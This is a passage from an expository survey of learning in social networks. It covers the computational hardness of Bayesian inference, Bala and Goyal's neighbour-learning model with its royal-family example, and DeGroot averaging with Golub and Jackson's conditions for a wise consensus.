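The observer also sees one more agent, whose signal favours state 0 with log-odds halfway between these two values. This leaves the observer with log-odds for state 1 of at least +0.00022n if every cover is large and at most −0.00022n if a small one exists. With 100,000 points, that means odds of about four billion to one for or against state 1. The observer must choose 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so an observer who could always find the right action fast could also solve the puzzle fast.

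This rules out good approximations as well as exact answers. The observer's correct belief is very close to either 0 or 1, so any method guaranteed to come within 49 percentage points of it would tell the two kinds of map apart. On larger maps the correct belief is closer to certainty, but working out which state it favours is no easier.

### Later rounds and fuller reports

A companion paper, *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018), starts from a different problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a logical formula. Each variable becomes an agent whose signal stands for true or false. The other agents' signals are so strong that a single satisfying assignment, if one exists, outweighs all the unsatisfying ones combined. In the third round, as before, the observer is therefore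 nearly certain of state 1 if the formula can be satisfied and of state 0 if it cannot.

They then built harder problems by letting agents who had solved one puzzle help to pose the next. These problems use a two-player game on a formula, in which one player sets some of the variables and tries to make the formula true, while the other sets the rest and tries to make it false. The network contains a chain of observers, each of whom sees one block of variables fewer than the one before. The last observer becomes nearly certain that the hidden signals record a game in which one player followed a winning strategy, and the state is the identity of the winner. Deciding who wins such games is PSPACE-hard, so choosing the observer's action is too. With K alternating blocks of variables, the difficulty appears 2K rounds after the first.

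Hązła and colleagues also found that the result still holds if all signals come from at most fifty distributions, if observation is mutual, and whatever rule agents follow when the odds are even. The problem's exact difficulty is still unknown, because the best general method they knew of uses exponential memory, more than a PSPACE problem would need.

Having agents announce their beliefs in full does not, in general, make the task easier. The 2017 paper proves this with a puzzle that has n items and n sets of three items, with each item in exactly three sets, and asks whether some of the sets together include every item exactly once. Each set becomes an agent with a two-valued signal. Each item becomes an agent who sees its three sets and a common extra agent, whose signal carries twice the weight of a set's. If all the item agents announce the belief that corresponds to a total weight of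 three, then either the extra agent saw 0 and every set saw 1, or the extra agent saw 1 and exactly one set per item saw 1. In the second case, the sets that saw 1 solve the puzzle. The signals are chosen so that the first case points strongly to state 1 and the second to state 0. If the puzzle has a solution, the second case is far more likely overall, so the observer should be nearly certain of state 0. Otherwise, the observer should be nearly certain of state 1.

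The 2018 paper also shows that computing a belief exactly can be #P-hard. In its construction, the observer's odds on state 1 are almost exactly the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᴺ, where N is the number of variables, so anyone who knew the odds precisely could recover the count. This result covers only exact beliefs, because a rough estimate of the odds is not hard to find in this construction. It is not known whether the PSPACE result extends to announced beliefs. The proof fails there because an intermediate observer's exact announcement depends on how many solutions that observer's puzzle has, while a choice between 0 and 1 does not reveal this number.

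### Networks where the calculation is short

Hazła and colleagues also found networks in which exact inference is fast. In a *transitive* network, an agent sees everyone whom its neighbours see, as in a queue where everyone sees all the earlier choices. If A sees B, A has also seen every action that B saw, so A can check which signals would have led B to act as it did. A keeps a short list of possible signals for each neighbour instead of one list of signal patterns for the whole network. For fifty agents with two-valued signals, this takes at most of the order of 40,000 operations.

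Loops make the vertex-cover network hard, since a point with several lines reaches the observer through several agents. In a *tree*, a network without loops, two neighbours of A are connected only through A, so their actions can be related only because both react to A. Kanoria and Tamuz remove this connection by imagining that a "zombie" takes A's place and follows a fixed sequence of actions whatever the others do. The neighbours' histories are then independent given the state, so A can calculate the probability of each history separately, using the corresponding probabilities for agents further away one round earlier. The result is exact as long as the zombie's actions are the ones that A actually took.

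This greatly shortens the work. In the fifth round, a person with five neighbours has about a million combinations of neighbours' histories to consider, instead of the 2⁴²⁵ patterns mentioned above. People also need few rounds. If signals are 85% accurate, the chance of error in such a tree falls from 15% in the first round to 0.076% in the third and about one in 700 billion in the fifth. The method also works with a few hubs whom many people watch, although each hub with a two-valued signal can double the work. Large random networks contain few short loops, so the method usually works on them for a fixed number of rounds, even if agents know only how the number of neighbours varies across the network. It is less suited to networks of friends, because two friends of the same person often know each other, and every such triangle is a loop.

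The shape of the network matters much less when signals are normally distributed and agents announce estimates. Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2016), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, study agents who each receive a normally distributed measurement of an unknown number and repeatedly announce their best estimate of it. Every announcement is a weighted average of the original measurements, and an agent who knows the network can work out the weights. Combining the announcements is then a standard problem in linear algebra, with matrices that have no more rows or columns than the network has agents.

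This example differs from the earlier one in its signals. If D, E and F had normally distributed signals, A should always give the sum of the two reports a weight of 2/3. With two-valued signals, a report can rule out particular patterns, and an exact reasoner has to use that information.

Under this process, every agent reaches the simple average of all the measurements after at most 2N·D rounds, where N is the number of agents and D is the *diameter*, the largest number of steps separating any two of them. This limit holds because an agent's estimate changes only when the agent learns a new combination of measurements, of which at most N are independent, and because everyone already agrees if one agent's estimate stays the same for 2D rounds. For 100 agents with a diameter of five, the limit is 1,000 rounds. On trees, the process takes only D rounds, the fewest possible in any network.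 In simulations on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, d, it ended after about N/d rounds. Mossel and colleagues conjecture that in any network the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to N.

Exact inference can also be fast in the sequential setting. Dasaratha and He give a method for normally distributed signals that takes about nd³ + n²d operations for n agents who each see at most d others. For 10,000 students who each see at most 100, that is about 20 billion operations, which take seconds to compute. This let them calculate exact results for whole college campuses.

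### How long agreement takes

Agents who choose between two actions may take far longer to settle than agents who announce estimates. The best general bound, which Hązła and colleagues draw from work by John Geanakoplos, is n × 2ⁿ rounds for n agents, or 10,240 rounds for ten. At any time, each agent can sort the 2ⁿ possible signal patterns into groups, where it cannot tell apart the patterns within a group. Every round before the process stops must split a group for at least one agent, and each agent's groups can be split fewer than 2ⁿ times.

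In 2018 it was unknown whether this bound could be improved, and no later work appears to have settled the question. Related results cover smaller problems. For example, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) shows that two Bayesian parties who respond to each other with actions come within ε of agreement, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 3/(2εδ) + 1 rounds, or 151 rounds if ε and δ are both 0.1. This result does not extend to exact agreement in a network, where most agents never observe one another.

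### What the theorems support

The hardness theorems concern worst cases. They show that every fast method fails on some networks and observations, but not how common such cases are. In the vertex-cover network, the observations that make inference hard are extremely unlikely. If a map has 1,000 points and every cover needs 99.9% of them, the chance that all the line agents choose 1 is less than one in 10³⁸⁰. Hazła and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open whether inference is also hard for signals that arise with reasonable probability. *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks* (2026) still cites the same NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness results as what is known about the repeated setting.

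The theorems establish that no fast rule can be right in every network, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. Each shortcut that economists have proposed must therefore be badly wrong in some networks. The theorems also weaken the defence that people need not calculate because they act *as if* they had. Some process has to produce the right action, and the limits on computation apply to unconscious processes too, unless brains can solve problems that computers cannot.

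Exact inference remains useful as a benchmark. The proof that exact reasoners come to agree uses only the fact that an agent could copy a neighbour, which is easy to do. But computing the exact benchmark for a particular large network with many loops may be infeasible, since a researcher simulating it would face the same calculation as the agents.

Replacing exact inference with a simple rule makes each agent's task easy, but some questions about the group stay hard. Úradník, Wang and Gao (2025), in *Maximizing Truth Learning in a Social Network is NP-hard*, consider a planner who chooses the order in which agents act so that as many as possible are right. Finding the best order is NP-hard whether the agents reason exactly or each follows the majority of its own signal and the choices it sees. Finding an order close to the best is also hard.

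We can also infer little from hardness about which shortcut people use, because there are many fast rules and they fail in different cases. Kanoria and Tamuz compare exact inference with a rule under which everyone copies the majority of their neighbours' actions from the previous round. In the tree where everyone has five neighbours and signals are 85% accurate, the majority rule has about a one in four billion chance of error in the fifth round. That is nearly 200 times the chance under exact inference, but few people would notice the difference.

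Hązła and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the calculation might help explain why honest people keep disagreeing when the theory predicts agreement. That could apply to large networks with many loops, if hard cases turn out to be common there, but it cannot explain mistakes in small groups. In the line of three, A has only one unseen signal to consider, so if A counts B's repeated action as new evidence, the cause must be something other than the computational limits these theorems describe.

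## Learning from neighbours' results while ignoring what their choices imply

The hardness theorems concern agents who see only what their neighbours do, but people can often also see how a choice turned out. A farmer can see a neighbour's crop, which is evidence about the seed whatever the neighbour's reason for planting it. *Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998) proposes an early shortcut for learning in networks based on this fact. Its agents apply Bayes' rule to every result they see, their own and their neighbours', but infer nothing from their neighbours' choices.

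In an earlier version, *Learning from Neighbors* (1996), Bala and Goyal call this "bounded Bayesian" learning and give two reasons for it. The first is that fully rational agents would be playing a game too complicated to analyse easily, in which each might try an option just to learn about it and would also have to work out what every neighbour's choice implied about people further away. The second is that these calculations would be hard to separate from the effect of the network's shape, which Bala and Goyal wanted to study. They therefore also assumed that agents maximise only their current-period payoff. They concede that the rule may be inefficient but describe it as consistent.

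### Two seeds

In Bala and Goyal's main example, farmers choose between an old seed and a new one. Everyone knows that the old seed gives a good harvest half the time. The new seed gives a good harvest with probability π in state 1 and 1 − π in state 0, where π is more than one half. A good harvest from the new seed is therefore evidence for state 1, and a bad one is evidence against it. If π is 70%, each of these harvests is as informative as one of the private signals in the earlier examples. Harvests from the old seed give no information about the state. A farmer plants the new seed as long as they think state 1 is more than 50% likely.

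Unlike the signals in earlier models, this evidence exists only if somebody plants the new seed. If everyone stops planting it, no further evidence arrives and nobody has a reason to try it again.

The rule avoids redundancy neglect because a farmer counts each harvest only once, and not again through a third person's choices. It also limits how far luck can mislead anyone. In state 1, each harvest multiplies a farmer's odds on state 0 by 3/7 with probability 0.7 and by 7/3 with probability 0.3, so on average the odds stay the same. The chance that they ever reach twenty times their starting value is therefore at most one in twenty, however long the farmer watches and whatever the neighbours plant.

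### Why everyone ends up with the same payoff

Bala and Goyal prove that in a strongly connected society, which they call simply *connected*, all agents have the same payoff in the long run:

1. Each agent's belief settles down, because the odds on a false state cannot keep swinging for ever if they stay the same on average.
2. An agent who uses an action again and again learns what it really pays, by the law of large numbers. The agent's long-run expected payoff is therefore the action's true payoff.
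3. If A observes B, A also sees an endless series of results from the action that B uses, and learns what that action pays. A would switch if it paid more than A's own action, so A ends up doing at least as well as B.
4. As in Gale and Kariv's proof, a chain of observation from B back to A makes their payoffs equal.

Bala and Goyal's conclusion is stronger than Gale and Kariv's in one respect, because their agents have equal payoffs in every possible history, apart from a set with probability zero, rather than only on average over all cases. If no two actions have the same payoff, everyone must end up choosing the same one.

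Differences can last only between equally good actions. Bala and Goyal consider two groups that start by favouring different seeds, both of which give a good harvest with probability π. Within each group, everyone sees everyone else. If each group has ten farmers and π is 70%, Bala and Goyal's theorem implies that the groups may keep their different seeds for ever as long as no more than two farmers in each group can see the other group. Those farmers see the other seed doing well, but they see more good harvests from their own. If all twenty see one another, everyone eventually plants the same seed.

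### The royal family

Even when all farmers earn the same payoff, that payoff may be low. In a finite society there is always some chance that early bad luck will turn everyone against the better seed. Bala and Goyal's best-known example, the original royal family, shows that this chance can remain even in an infinite society, where infinitely many farmers test the seed in the first season.

Farmers stand in an endless line. Each sees their own harvest, those of the farmers on either side, and those of five royals whom everyone observes. The new seed is better, and each farmer initially thinks the probability of this is above 50% but below a limit that depends on π. When π is 70%, the limit is 84.5%, which is the probability a farmer who started at 50% would reach after seeing two good harvests from the new seed. Everyone therefore plants the new seed in the first season.

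Suppose all five royal harvests fail. Each farmer then sees these five bad harvests and at most three good ones nearby. A surplus of two bad harvests is enough to outweigh any starting belief below 84.5%, so every farmer in the line drops the new seed in the second season, and nobody plants it again. About 70% of the first season's harvests were good, but no farmer saw more than three of the good ones.

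All five harvests fail with probability (1 − π)⁵, again about once in 410 cases when π is 70%. The society can also go wrong in less simple ways. In Bala and Goyal's simulations with 100 agents and one to ten royals, the chance of ending up with the worse action reached 20% in some settings.

Ignoring choices does not cause this failure. Once the royal harvests have failed, every farmer gives up the new seed whatever happened nearby, so even an exact reasoner would learn nothing from seeing a neighbour do so. The farmers' short-sightedness matters more, because a farmer who cared about future harvests might keep a trial plot going. But patience does not always prevent failure, because Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) show in *Supplement to “Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks”* that a large enough royal family can also mislead exact reasoners who see only actions and care about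 later rounds.

*Learning in Networks*, a laboratory experiment in which people saw their neighbours' guesses about the state, compared a royal family network with a network of random links and one divided into communities. A wrong consensus was more likely to last in the royal family network than in the other two.

### Neighbourhoods that do not overlap

If the royals are removed and each farmer sees only the two adjacent ones, the society adopts the better seed with probability one. Extra links can therefore make everyone worse off, as in Noguchi and colleagues' three-agent example. The added link in that example made an action less informative, while links to the royals expose everyone to the same bad luck at the same time.

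Bala and Goyal call two agents *locally independent* if their neighbourhoods do not overlap, where a neighbourhood includes the agent. In the line without royals, farmers three places apart are locally independent. If π is 70%, the chance that a farmer's good harvests from the new seed never fall behind the bad ones, however often the farmer plants it, is 1 − 0.3/0.7, or 4/7. The chance that this is true of all three farmers in a neighbourhood is (4/7)³, or 18.7%. In that case, if everyone starts with a belief above 50%, the farmer in the middle never sees evidence that would justify giving up the new seed, and plants it for ever.

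One such farmer is enough for the whole society to end up with the better seed, because the neighbours see an endless series of results from it and everyone's long-run payoff is the same. The society therefore fails only if every separate neighbourhood has bad luck. A ring of 30 farmers has ten non-overlapping neighbourhoods, so the chance of failure is at most 0.813¹⁰, or about 13%. For 300 farmers it is at most about one in a billion, and in an infinite line it is zero. In Bala and Goyal's simulations of rings, the chance also falls roughly exponentially with the number of agents.

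Bala and Goyal point out that the argument depends on agents drawing no conclusions from one another's choices. A farmer who did so might give up the new seed because a neighbour had, and the neighbour might have given it up because of a bad harvest several farms away. Luck in separate neighbourhoods would then no longer be independent.

A royal family that everyone observes removes local independence, because every neighbourhood then includes the royals. The society still adopts the better seed if enough farmers cannot see the royals. For example, if only the farmers on one half of the endless line see them, the other half still contains infinitely many separate neighbourhoods.

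A society in which everyone sees the royals can also succeed if results in favour of the better action can be arbitrarily strong evidence, as with normally distributed yields. Somebody will then see a harvest good enough to outweigh the royals' bad luck. Unbounded signals play a similar role when agents see only actions. But if bad harvests can be arbitrarily strong evidence and good ones cannot, a single royal may turn everyone against the better seed, even if they all began very optimistic, provided their initial beliefs were below some level short of certainty. Another remedy is for initial beliefs to vary so widely that, whatever the truth is, some agents are almost sure of it from the start. Bala and Goyal admit that this is a strong assumption, since one such optimist does virtually all of the society's learning.

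They also simulated 400 farmers on a grid, each of whom saw eight others. The new seed gave a good harvest 55% of the time, against 50% for the old one, and only three farmers tried it at first. One of them soon gave up, but clusters of adopters grew around the other two. About 15% of farmers had adopted the new seed after 50 seasons, 41% after 100, and nearly all after 200. This S-shaped curve resembles the one that Zvi Griliches found for hybrid corn in the United States, but the resemblance is only weak support for the learning rule, because many processes that spread from person to person produce such a curve.

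### Popularity in place of memory

Bala and Goyal contrast their agents with those in Ellison and Fudenberg's *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning* (1993). The agents in that paper keep no record of the past, not even of their own experience. They compare how two technologies have done recently, and may also give extra weight to the more popular one.

Suppose the better seed yields one tonne more on average, but the weather shifts this difference by anything from −3 to +3 tonnes, all equally likely. Each season some farmers reconsider and choose the seed that did better last time. The better seed yields more in two seasons out of three, so on average two-thirds of farmers grow it, and the share never settles. If farmers also consider popularity, those reconsidering choose the better seed only if its advantage last season was at least m(1 − 2x) tonnes, where x is the share of farmers who already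 grow it and m is the weight on popularity.

With m = 3, the better seed eventually takes over. Once more than five-sixths of farmers grow it, its popularity is worth more than two tonnes, which is the most it can lose by in a season, so nobody leaves it. If hardly anyone grows it, it faces a handicap of about three tonnes, but it can win by up to four, so a good season can bring it back. Any m between 2 and 4 has the same effect. With a smaller m farmers keep switching, and with a larger one they may become stuck with the worse seed. Popularity takes the place of memory, because a seed that has done well over many seasons is widely grown. Bala and Goyal's agents, whose beliefs already sum up all the results they have seen, need neither this substitute nor the right value of m.

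Ellison and Fudenberg (1995), in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning*, found that people are more likely to end up making the same choice if they communicate less. This is probably because people who ask few others seldom hear about the rarer option. If 90% of farmers grow one seed, a farmer who asks two others hears only about that seed 81% of the time, while a farmer who asks twenty does so only 12% of the time. In Bala and Goyal's two groups, more communication makes identical choices more likely, because their farmers remember everything and more links between the groups make the groups' evidence more alike.

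### What the choices would have added

Bala and Goyal's farmers lose information whenever a neighbour has seen something that they have not. Suppose that farmers A, B and C stand in a line, π is 70%, and all three start with a 60% belief in the new seed and plant it. A's harvest fails and B's succeeds, which leaves A's belief at 60%. If B then returns to the old seed, C's harvest must have failed, and A's exact belief is 39%. If B stays with the new seed, C's harvest must have succeeded, and A's exact belief is 78%. If A ignores B's choice, A's belief stays at 60% in both cases.

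When A's and B's harvests are alike, C's result would not change A's choice. An exact reasoner in A's position therefore chooses as well as someone who saw all three harvests. Based on the first season's harvests alone, such a reasoner chooses the better seed 78.4% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a farmer who ignores what neighbours' choices imply. The loss is modest, and in a connected society everyone still ends up with the same payoff.

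If everybody sees the same results, others' choices add no information for someone who calculates perfectly, but they may still help people who make mistakes. In *Learning Through Imitation*, groups of eight guessed the colour of an urn over twenty rounds, and each draw matched the urn's colour 60% of the time. Some groups saw all their members' draws, while others also saw the members' past guesses. The guesses contained no further evidence about the urn, but the people who saw them were right more often. They relied on others' guesses mainly when the draws were close to even and the majority colour was hard to tell. A person who ignored others' choices would lose this check on their own arithmetic.

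The shortcut fails completely when results are hidden, because a neighbour's action is then the only evidence about what the neighbour knows. Most later work on repeated learning assumes that results are hidden, which, as Huang and colleagues explain, removes any motive to experiment. The formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues give for a queue includes a term for the evidence in each observed action. Bala and Goyal's agents in effect set that term to zero. If A, B and C used the shortcut, each with one private signal that was 70% accurate, and saw only one another's actions, each would follow its own signal in every round and be right 70% of the time, no better than an agent with no neighbours.

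## Averaging neighbours' views

When nobody can see results, a person can learn from neighbours only through their views, and the simplest way to use those views is to average them. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the standard version of this rule in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their view with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' latest views.

Averaging is attractive because a person can do it without knowing the network's structure, remembering earlier rounds or working out how neighbours reason. With five neighbours, each round takes six multiplications and five additions, whereas an exact reasoner in the fifth round may have to consider 2⁴²⁵ signal patterns. Averaging also spreads information well beyond the neighbourhood, because a neighbour's view already reflects views from further away. In some networks, a group that averages eventually uses its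 signals as well as exact reasoners would.

### The rule and its consensus

Most of the examples below concern an unknown number, such as the yield of a new seed. Each agent's first view is its private signal, which equals the true number plus an independent error, and all signals are equally accurate. Let Tᵢⱼ be the weight that agent i gives to agent j's view. The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to one. Then

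new view of i = Tᵢ₁ × (old view of 1) + … + Tᵢₙ × (old view of n).

The matrix T, which lists everybody's weights, stays the same from round to round.

In a strongly connected network, the views almost always converge to a single number. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so the highest view in the group can never rise and the lowest can never fall, and repeated averaging brings the two together. The exception is a network where views cycle. For example, two agents who each adopt the other's view will swap opinions forever. This can't happen if at least one agent keeps some weight on its own view.

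The consensus is a weighted average of the agents' initial views, and the weight on an agent's initial view is that agent's influence. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, find these weights by noting that the consensus is the same whether averaging starts from the initial views or from the views after one round. An agent's influence is therefore the sum of its listeners' influences, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives the agent's views.

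If observation is mutual and everyone gives equal weight to each view they hear, including their own, a person's influence on the consensus is proportional to the number of views they hear. In the line of three, A and C each hear two views and B hears three, so the influences of A, B and C are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The consensus carries as much information as 49/17, or about 2.88, of the three signals.

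### Counting the same signal again

The first round of averaging can be exactly right. If the signals are normally distributed and equally accurate, and nobody has prior information, the best estimate from several signals is their simple average. If some signals are more accurate than others, each signal's best weight is proportional to its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error.

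Averaging goes wrong in the second round. Call the three signals in the line a, b and c. After one round, A's view is (a + b)/2 and B's is (a + b + c)/3. B now has the best possible estimate, so B should keep it, and A and C should copy it. Instead, B averages again and gets (5a + 8b + 5c)/18, which is only as precise as the average of 2.84 signals. B has counted its own signal both directly and through the views of A and C, which already included it. A gets (5a + 5b + 2c)/12, which is as precise as the average of 2.67 signals, when copying B would have given it the precision of all three.

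The rule keeps the weights fixed, but the right weights change from round to round and depend on who has already heard whom. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to account for repetition *persuasion bias*. It is redundancy neglect applied to views rather than actions. In the earlier *A Model of Persuasion* (2000), they suggest that people with this bias act as though those they listen to were a representative sample of everyone with useful information. A person's influence therefore depends on connections as well as accuracy. B has 1.5 times as much influence as A, although its signal is no better.

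DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that when a group discusses several issues at once and approaches agreement, the remaining disagreements line up along a single left-right spectrum, with each person's place on it determined by the network. In the line of three, for example, the gap between A's and C's views halves in every round. The only other pattern of disagreement, in which A and C agree with each other but not with B, shrinks to a sixth of its size in each round and soon becomes negligible. After a few rounds, B is therefore almost exactly midway between A and C on every issue, whatever their initial opinions.

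### Which large groups get it right

Losing a small fraction of one signal out of three hardly matters, but in large groups the outcome depends on the network. Golub and Jackson call a growing society *wise* if its consensus approaches the truth as the number of agents increases. They prove that this happens if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero.

The condition follows from the effective number of signals in the consensus. Influences add up to one, so this number is one divided by the sum of their squares. If the largest influence is s, that sum is between s² and s, so the effective number is between 1/s and 1/s². It can grow without limit only if s goes to zero.

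Consider a ring, where each agent hears itself and the agents on either side. Everyone hears three views, so everyone has the same influence, and a ring of n agents uses all n signals. In a star, a hub hears everyone and each of the other agents hears only itself and the hub. With n agents, the hub hears n views and the others hear two each, which gives the hub an influence of n/(3n − 2) and everyone else 2/(3n − 2). The effective number is

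(3n − 2)² / (n² + 4(n − 1)).

In a star network, the consensus is as accurate as the average of 5.8 independent signals when there are 10 agents, and 8.5 when there are 100. The hub of a large star has about a third of the influence. The other agents' errors average out, but a third of the hub's error remains, so the consensus is never more accurate than the average of nine signals.

This loss comes from averaging, not from the network. After one round the hub holds the simple average of all the signals, and exact reasoners would all adopt it in the next round. In the star of 100, averaging loses information equivalent to more than 90 signals, even though the hub had already combined them correctly.

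Other weights would equalise influence in the star. Suppose there are 100 agents and the hub still weights everyone equally, but each of the others gives the hub a weight of 1% instead of 50%. Everyone's influence is then exactly 1/100, and the consensus uses all 100 signals. However, disagreements fade more slowly, and one between two of the outer agents takes 69 rounds to halve instead of one. Golub and Jackson find that, in a star with adjustable weights, the hub's influence depends on how much weight it receives relative to how much it gives. If the hub gives the others only 1% of its weight in total and receives 1% from each of them, its influence is one half.

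How quickly people agree does not determine how accurate their consensus is. If they all listen to one person, they agree at once on that person's signal. They also agree at once if they all weight everybody equally, but on the best estimate. A ring of 100 reaches an accurate consensus slowly, and the broadest disagreements around it take more than 500 rounds to halve. Its members benefit long before they agree, however, since after ten rounds each one's view is already worth about nine signals, more than the star of 100 ever achieves.

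A commentator whom everyone follows does more lasting damage to averagers than to exact reasoners. If everyone else gives one commentator at least 10% of their weight, the commentator's influence on the consensus is at least 1/11, even if the commentator listens only to others. The consensus is then worth at most 121 independent signals, however large the society. Golub and Jackson prove that a society cannot be wise if a group of limited size receives, directly or through others, some minimum share of everyone's weight. This resembles Bala and Goyal's royal family, but Acemoglu and colleagues' exact reasoners can learn despite such a person.

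A large society can reach an inaccurate consensus even without celebrities. For example, people might stand in a long line, each giving two-thirds of their weight to the person in front and one-third to the person behind, while the person at the front keeps two-thirds on their own view. Nobody receives much direct attention, but views flow mostly from front to back. The person at the front has an influence of about one half, the next about a quarter, and so on, so the consensus is about as accurate as the average of three people's signals, however long the line is. Golub and Jackson give two conditions that together guarantee wisdom. Small groups must not receive vastly more weight than they give out, and any group above a certain size must give some minimum weight to the rest of society.

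Golub and Jackson's result also assumes that everybody starts with a signal. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) studies networks where many people begin with no view and adopt one when it reaches them. The weight on a signal is then essentially the share of people who are closer to its holder than to any other informed person, with well-connected people counting for more. Suppose ten people in a ring of 100 have signals. If nine of them occupy every other place along one stretch and the tenth is on the far side, the tenth person's signal gets 42% of the weight, and the ten signals together are only as informative as 3.6 equally weighted ones. A network that passes Golub and Jackson's test may use only a fraction of its information.

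### Deriving a rule from limited memory

DeGroot's rule is easy to state, but it is less clear why people should average views rather than combine them in some other way. Mossel and Tamuz's objection that simple rules leave too much freedom applies to this rule too. Several researchers have tried to answer it by deriving a rule from an assumption about what people fail to do.

Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, start from *imperfect recall*. A person with imperfect recall treats the neighbours' current beliefs as a complete summary of what they know and ignores how those beliefs came about. Three further conditions concern what people do with the beliefs:

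- Relabelling the states makes no difference.
- A neighbour's greater confidence in a state makes the listener more confident in it too.
- The listener's relative belief in any two states depends only on what the neighbours think about those two.

Exact reasoners meet these three conditions in some networks, including trees. If there are at least three possible states, a person with imperfect recall who meets the conditions must follow a *log-linear* rule, in which the log-odds between any two states are a weighted sum of the person's and the neighbours' log-odds.

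Averaging probabilities violates the last condition. Suppose one doctor gives diseases X, Y and Z probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. The averages are 35%, 20% and 45%, so X is 1.75 times as likely as Y. If a test then rules out Z, the ratio stays at 1.75. But if the doctors learn the test result before averaging, their probabilities for X are 67% and 50%, and the average makes X only 1.4 times as likely as Y. Averaging the log-odds gives a ratio of 1.41 in either order. Molavi and colleagues obtain DeGroot's rule for probabilities by replacing the last condition with one under which a person's new belief in a state depends only on the neighbours' beliefs in that state. An earlier version of their paper, *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2015), describes DeGroot's rule as a double deviation from exact inference, since forgetting alone leads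 to the log-linear rule.

Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions*, derive similar rules in a different way. Their agents work out the correct response to their neighbours' first reports and then repeat it out of habit in every later round. When agents report estimates of a number, this habit amounts to DeGroot's averaging only under restrictive conditions, including that neighbours' signals be about equally precise. When they report beliefs about a list of possible states, they multiply the beliefs together, which is equivalent to adding log-odds. This rule needs no special weights, because a neighbour with better evidence reports larger log-odds and so counts for more. Levy and Razin (2018), in *Information diffusion in networks with the Bayesian Peer Influence heuristic*, propose the same kind of rule and show that it agrees with Bayes' rule whenever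 the sources are independent given the state.

The size of the weights matters as much as the log-linear form. If they add up to one, the group averages its log-odds and never becomes more confident than its most confident member. An average is a good estimate of a number, but it poorly reflects how much evidence supports it. In the line of three, if all the signals are 1 and each is 70% accurate, everyone's belief stays at 70%, although the correct belief is 92.7%.

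If every weight is one, agents become far too confident instead. Suppose A and B saw 1 and C saw 0, so the correct belief in state 1 is 70%. After five rounds of adding log-odds, A's odds on state 1 are about 100 billion to one. The relative weights on the three signals are reasonable, and in the long run they are worth 2.91 signals, slightly more than under averaging. But each round multiplies everyone's log-odds by about 2.4 without any new evidence. Rahimian and Jadbabaie prove that such a group becomes certain of whichever state has the highest influence-weighted likelihood, however little evidence it started with.

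An agent who remembers earlier reports could avoid this double counting by subtracting them. When A adds its own latest log-odds, which contain its own signal and B's, to B's latest, which contain all three signals, it counts its own signal and B's twice. Subtracting both agents' first reports leaves each signal counted once. Molavi and colleagues show that exact reasoners in certain networks do something like this, and may give negative weights to their neighbours' older reports. When agents keep receiving new signals, forgetting does less harm, and suitable weights can still lead everyone to the truth.

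### When only choices are visible

All these rules assume that people can see one another's full views. If they see only a choice between two options, the nearest equivalent of averaging is a vote. When Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016) apply their idea of repeating the first response to this case in *Bayesian Learning without Recall*, the rule becomes a weighted majority or a threshold. Whether the group agrees, and whether it is right, then depends on the patterns of choices that persist from one round to the next.

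Following the majority can preserve mistakes. Suppose that each agent in a ring receives one signal that is 70% accurate, acts on it, and from then on follows the majority among its own last choice and those of its two neighbours. Two adjacent agents who make the same choice, right or wrong, will never change, because each always sees at least two of the three votes for that choice. An agent can switch only if both neighbours disagree with it. In a long ring, 30% of agents are wrong at first, 21.6% after one round of voting, and 19.4% once choices settle. If the agents instead averaged their log-odds with their neighbours', a long ring would almost always end up unanimous and right.

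Votes lose information because a bare majority looks the same as unanimity. Averaging lets a slight surplus of evidence in one part of the ring shift its neighbours' views a little, and those neighbours then shift the views of the next ones. With votes, a shift too small to change a choice has no effect.

The star has a different problem, since each outer agent counts only two votes, its own and the hub's, and these may tie. If outer agents keep their own choice in a tie, they never change, and about 30% of them stay wrong even though the hub has the right answer. If they copy the hub instead, the result depends on whether the hub's first choice matched the majority. When it did not, the hub adopts the majority view while the outer agents adopt the hub's old one, and they swap views in every later round. Local majority can work very well in other networks, as in Kanoria and Tamuz's tree,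 but unlike averaging, it does not guarantee a consensus.

### Mishearing and the first opinion

Averaging also relies on people hearing one another correctly. In *Consensus and Disagreement*, Banerjee and Compte (2023) study a model in which agents can mishear one another and each agent chooses how to average.

Without errors, the case for averaging is stronger than Golub and Jackson's. Suppose an agent can't change the relative weights it gives its neighbours but can choose how far to move towards the neighbours' average in each round. An agent who moves slowly has more influence on the consensus. Since everyone ends up with the same view, everyone wants it to be accurate. An agent's best influence, given what the others do, equals the sum of everyone's squared influences. This sum is the same for everyone, so in equilibrium all the influences are equal and the group uses every signal,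 even in a star network. The agents don't need to understand the network to reach this equilibrium if they can find a good speed by trial and error over many different problems.

Small but persistent errors undo this result. Suppose two people each start with a signal whose error has a standard deviation of 1, and each moves halfway to the other's view in every round. One of them always hears the other's view as 0.1 higher than it is. That person's view rises, the other's follows, and the first person hears the raised view as higher still. Their common view climbs by 0.025 per round, so it is off by 2.5 after 100 rounds and keeps climbing. Banerjee and Compte prove that for almost any set of persistent errors, averaging in any connected network makes everyone's view drift without limit.

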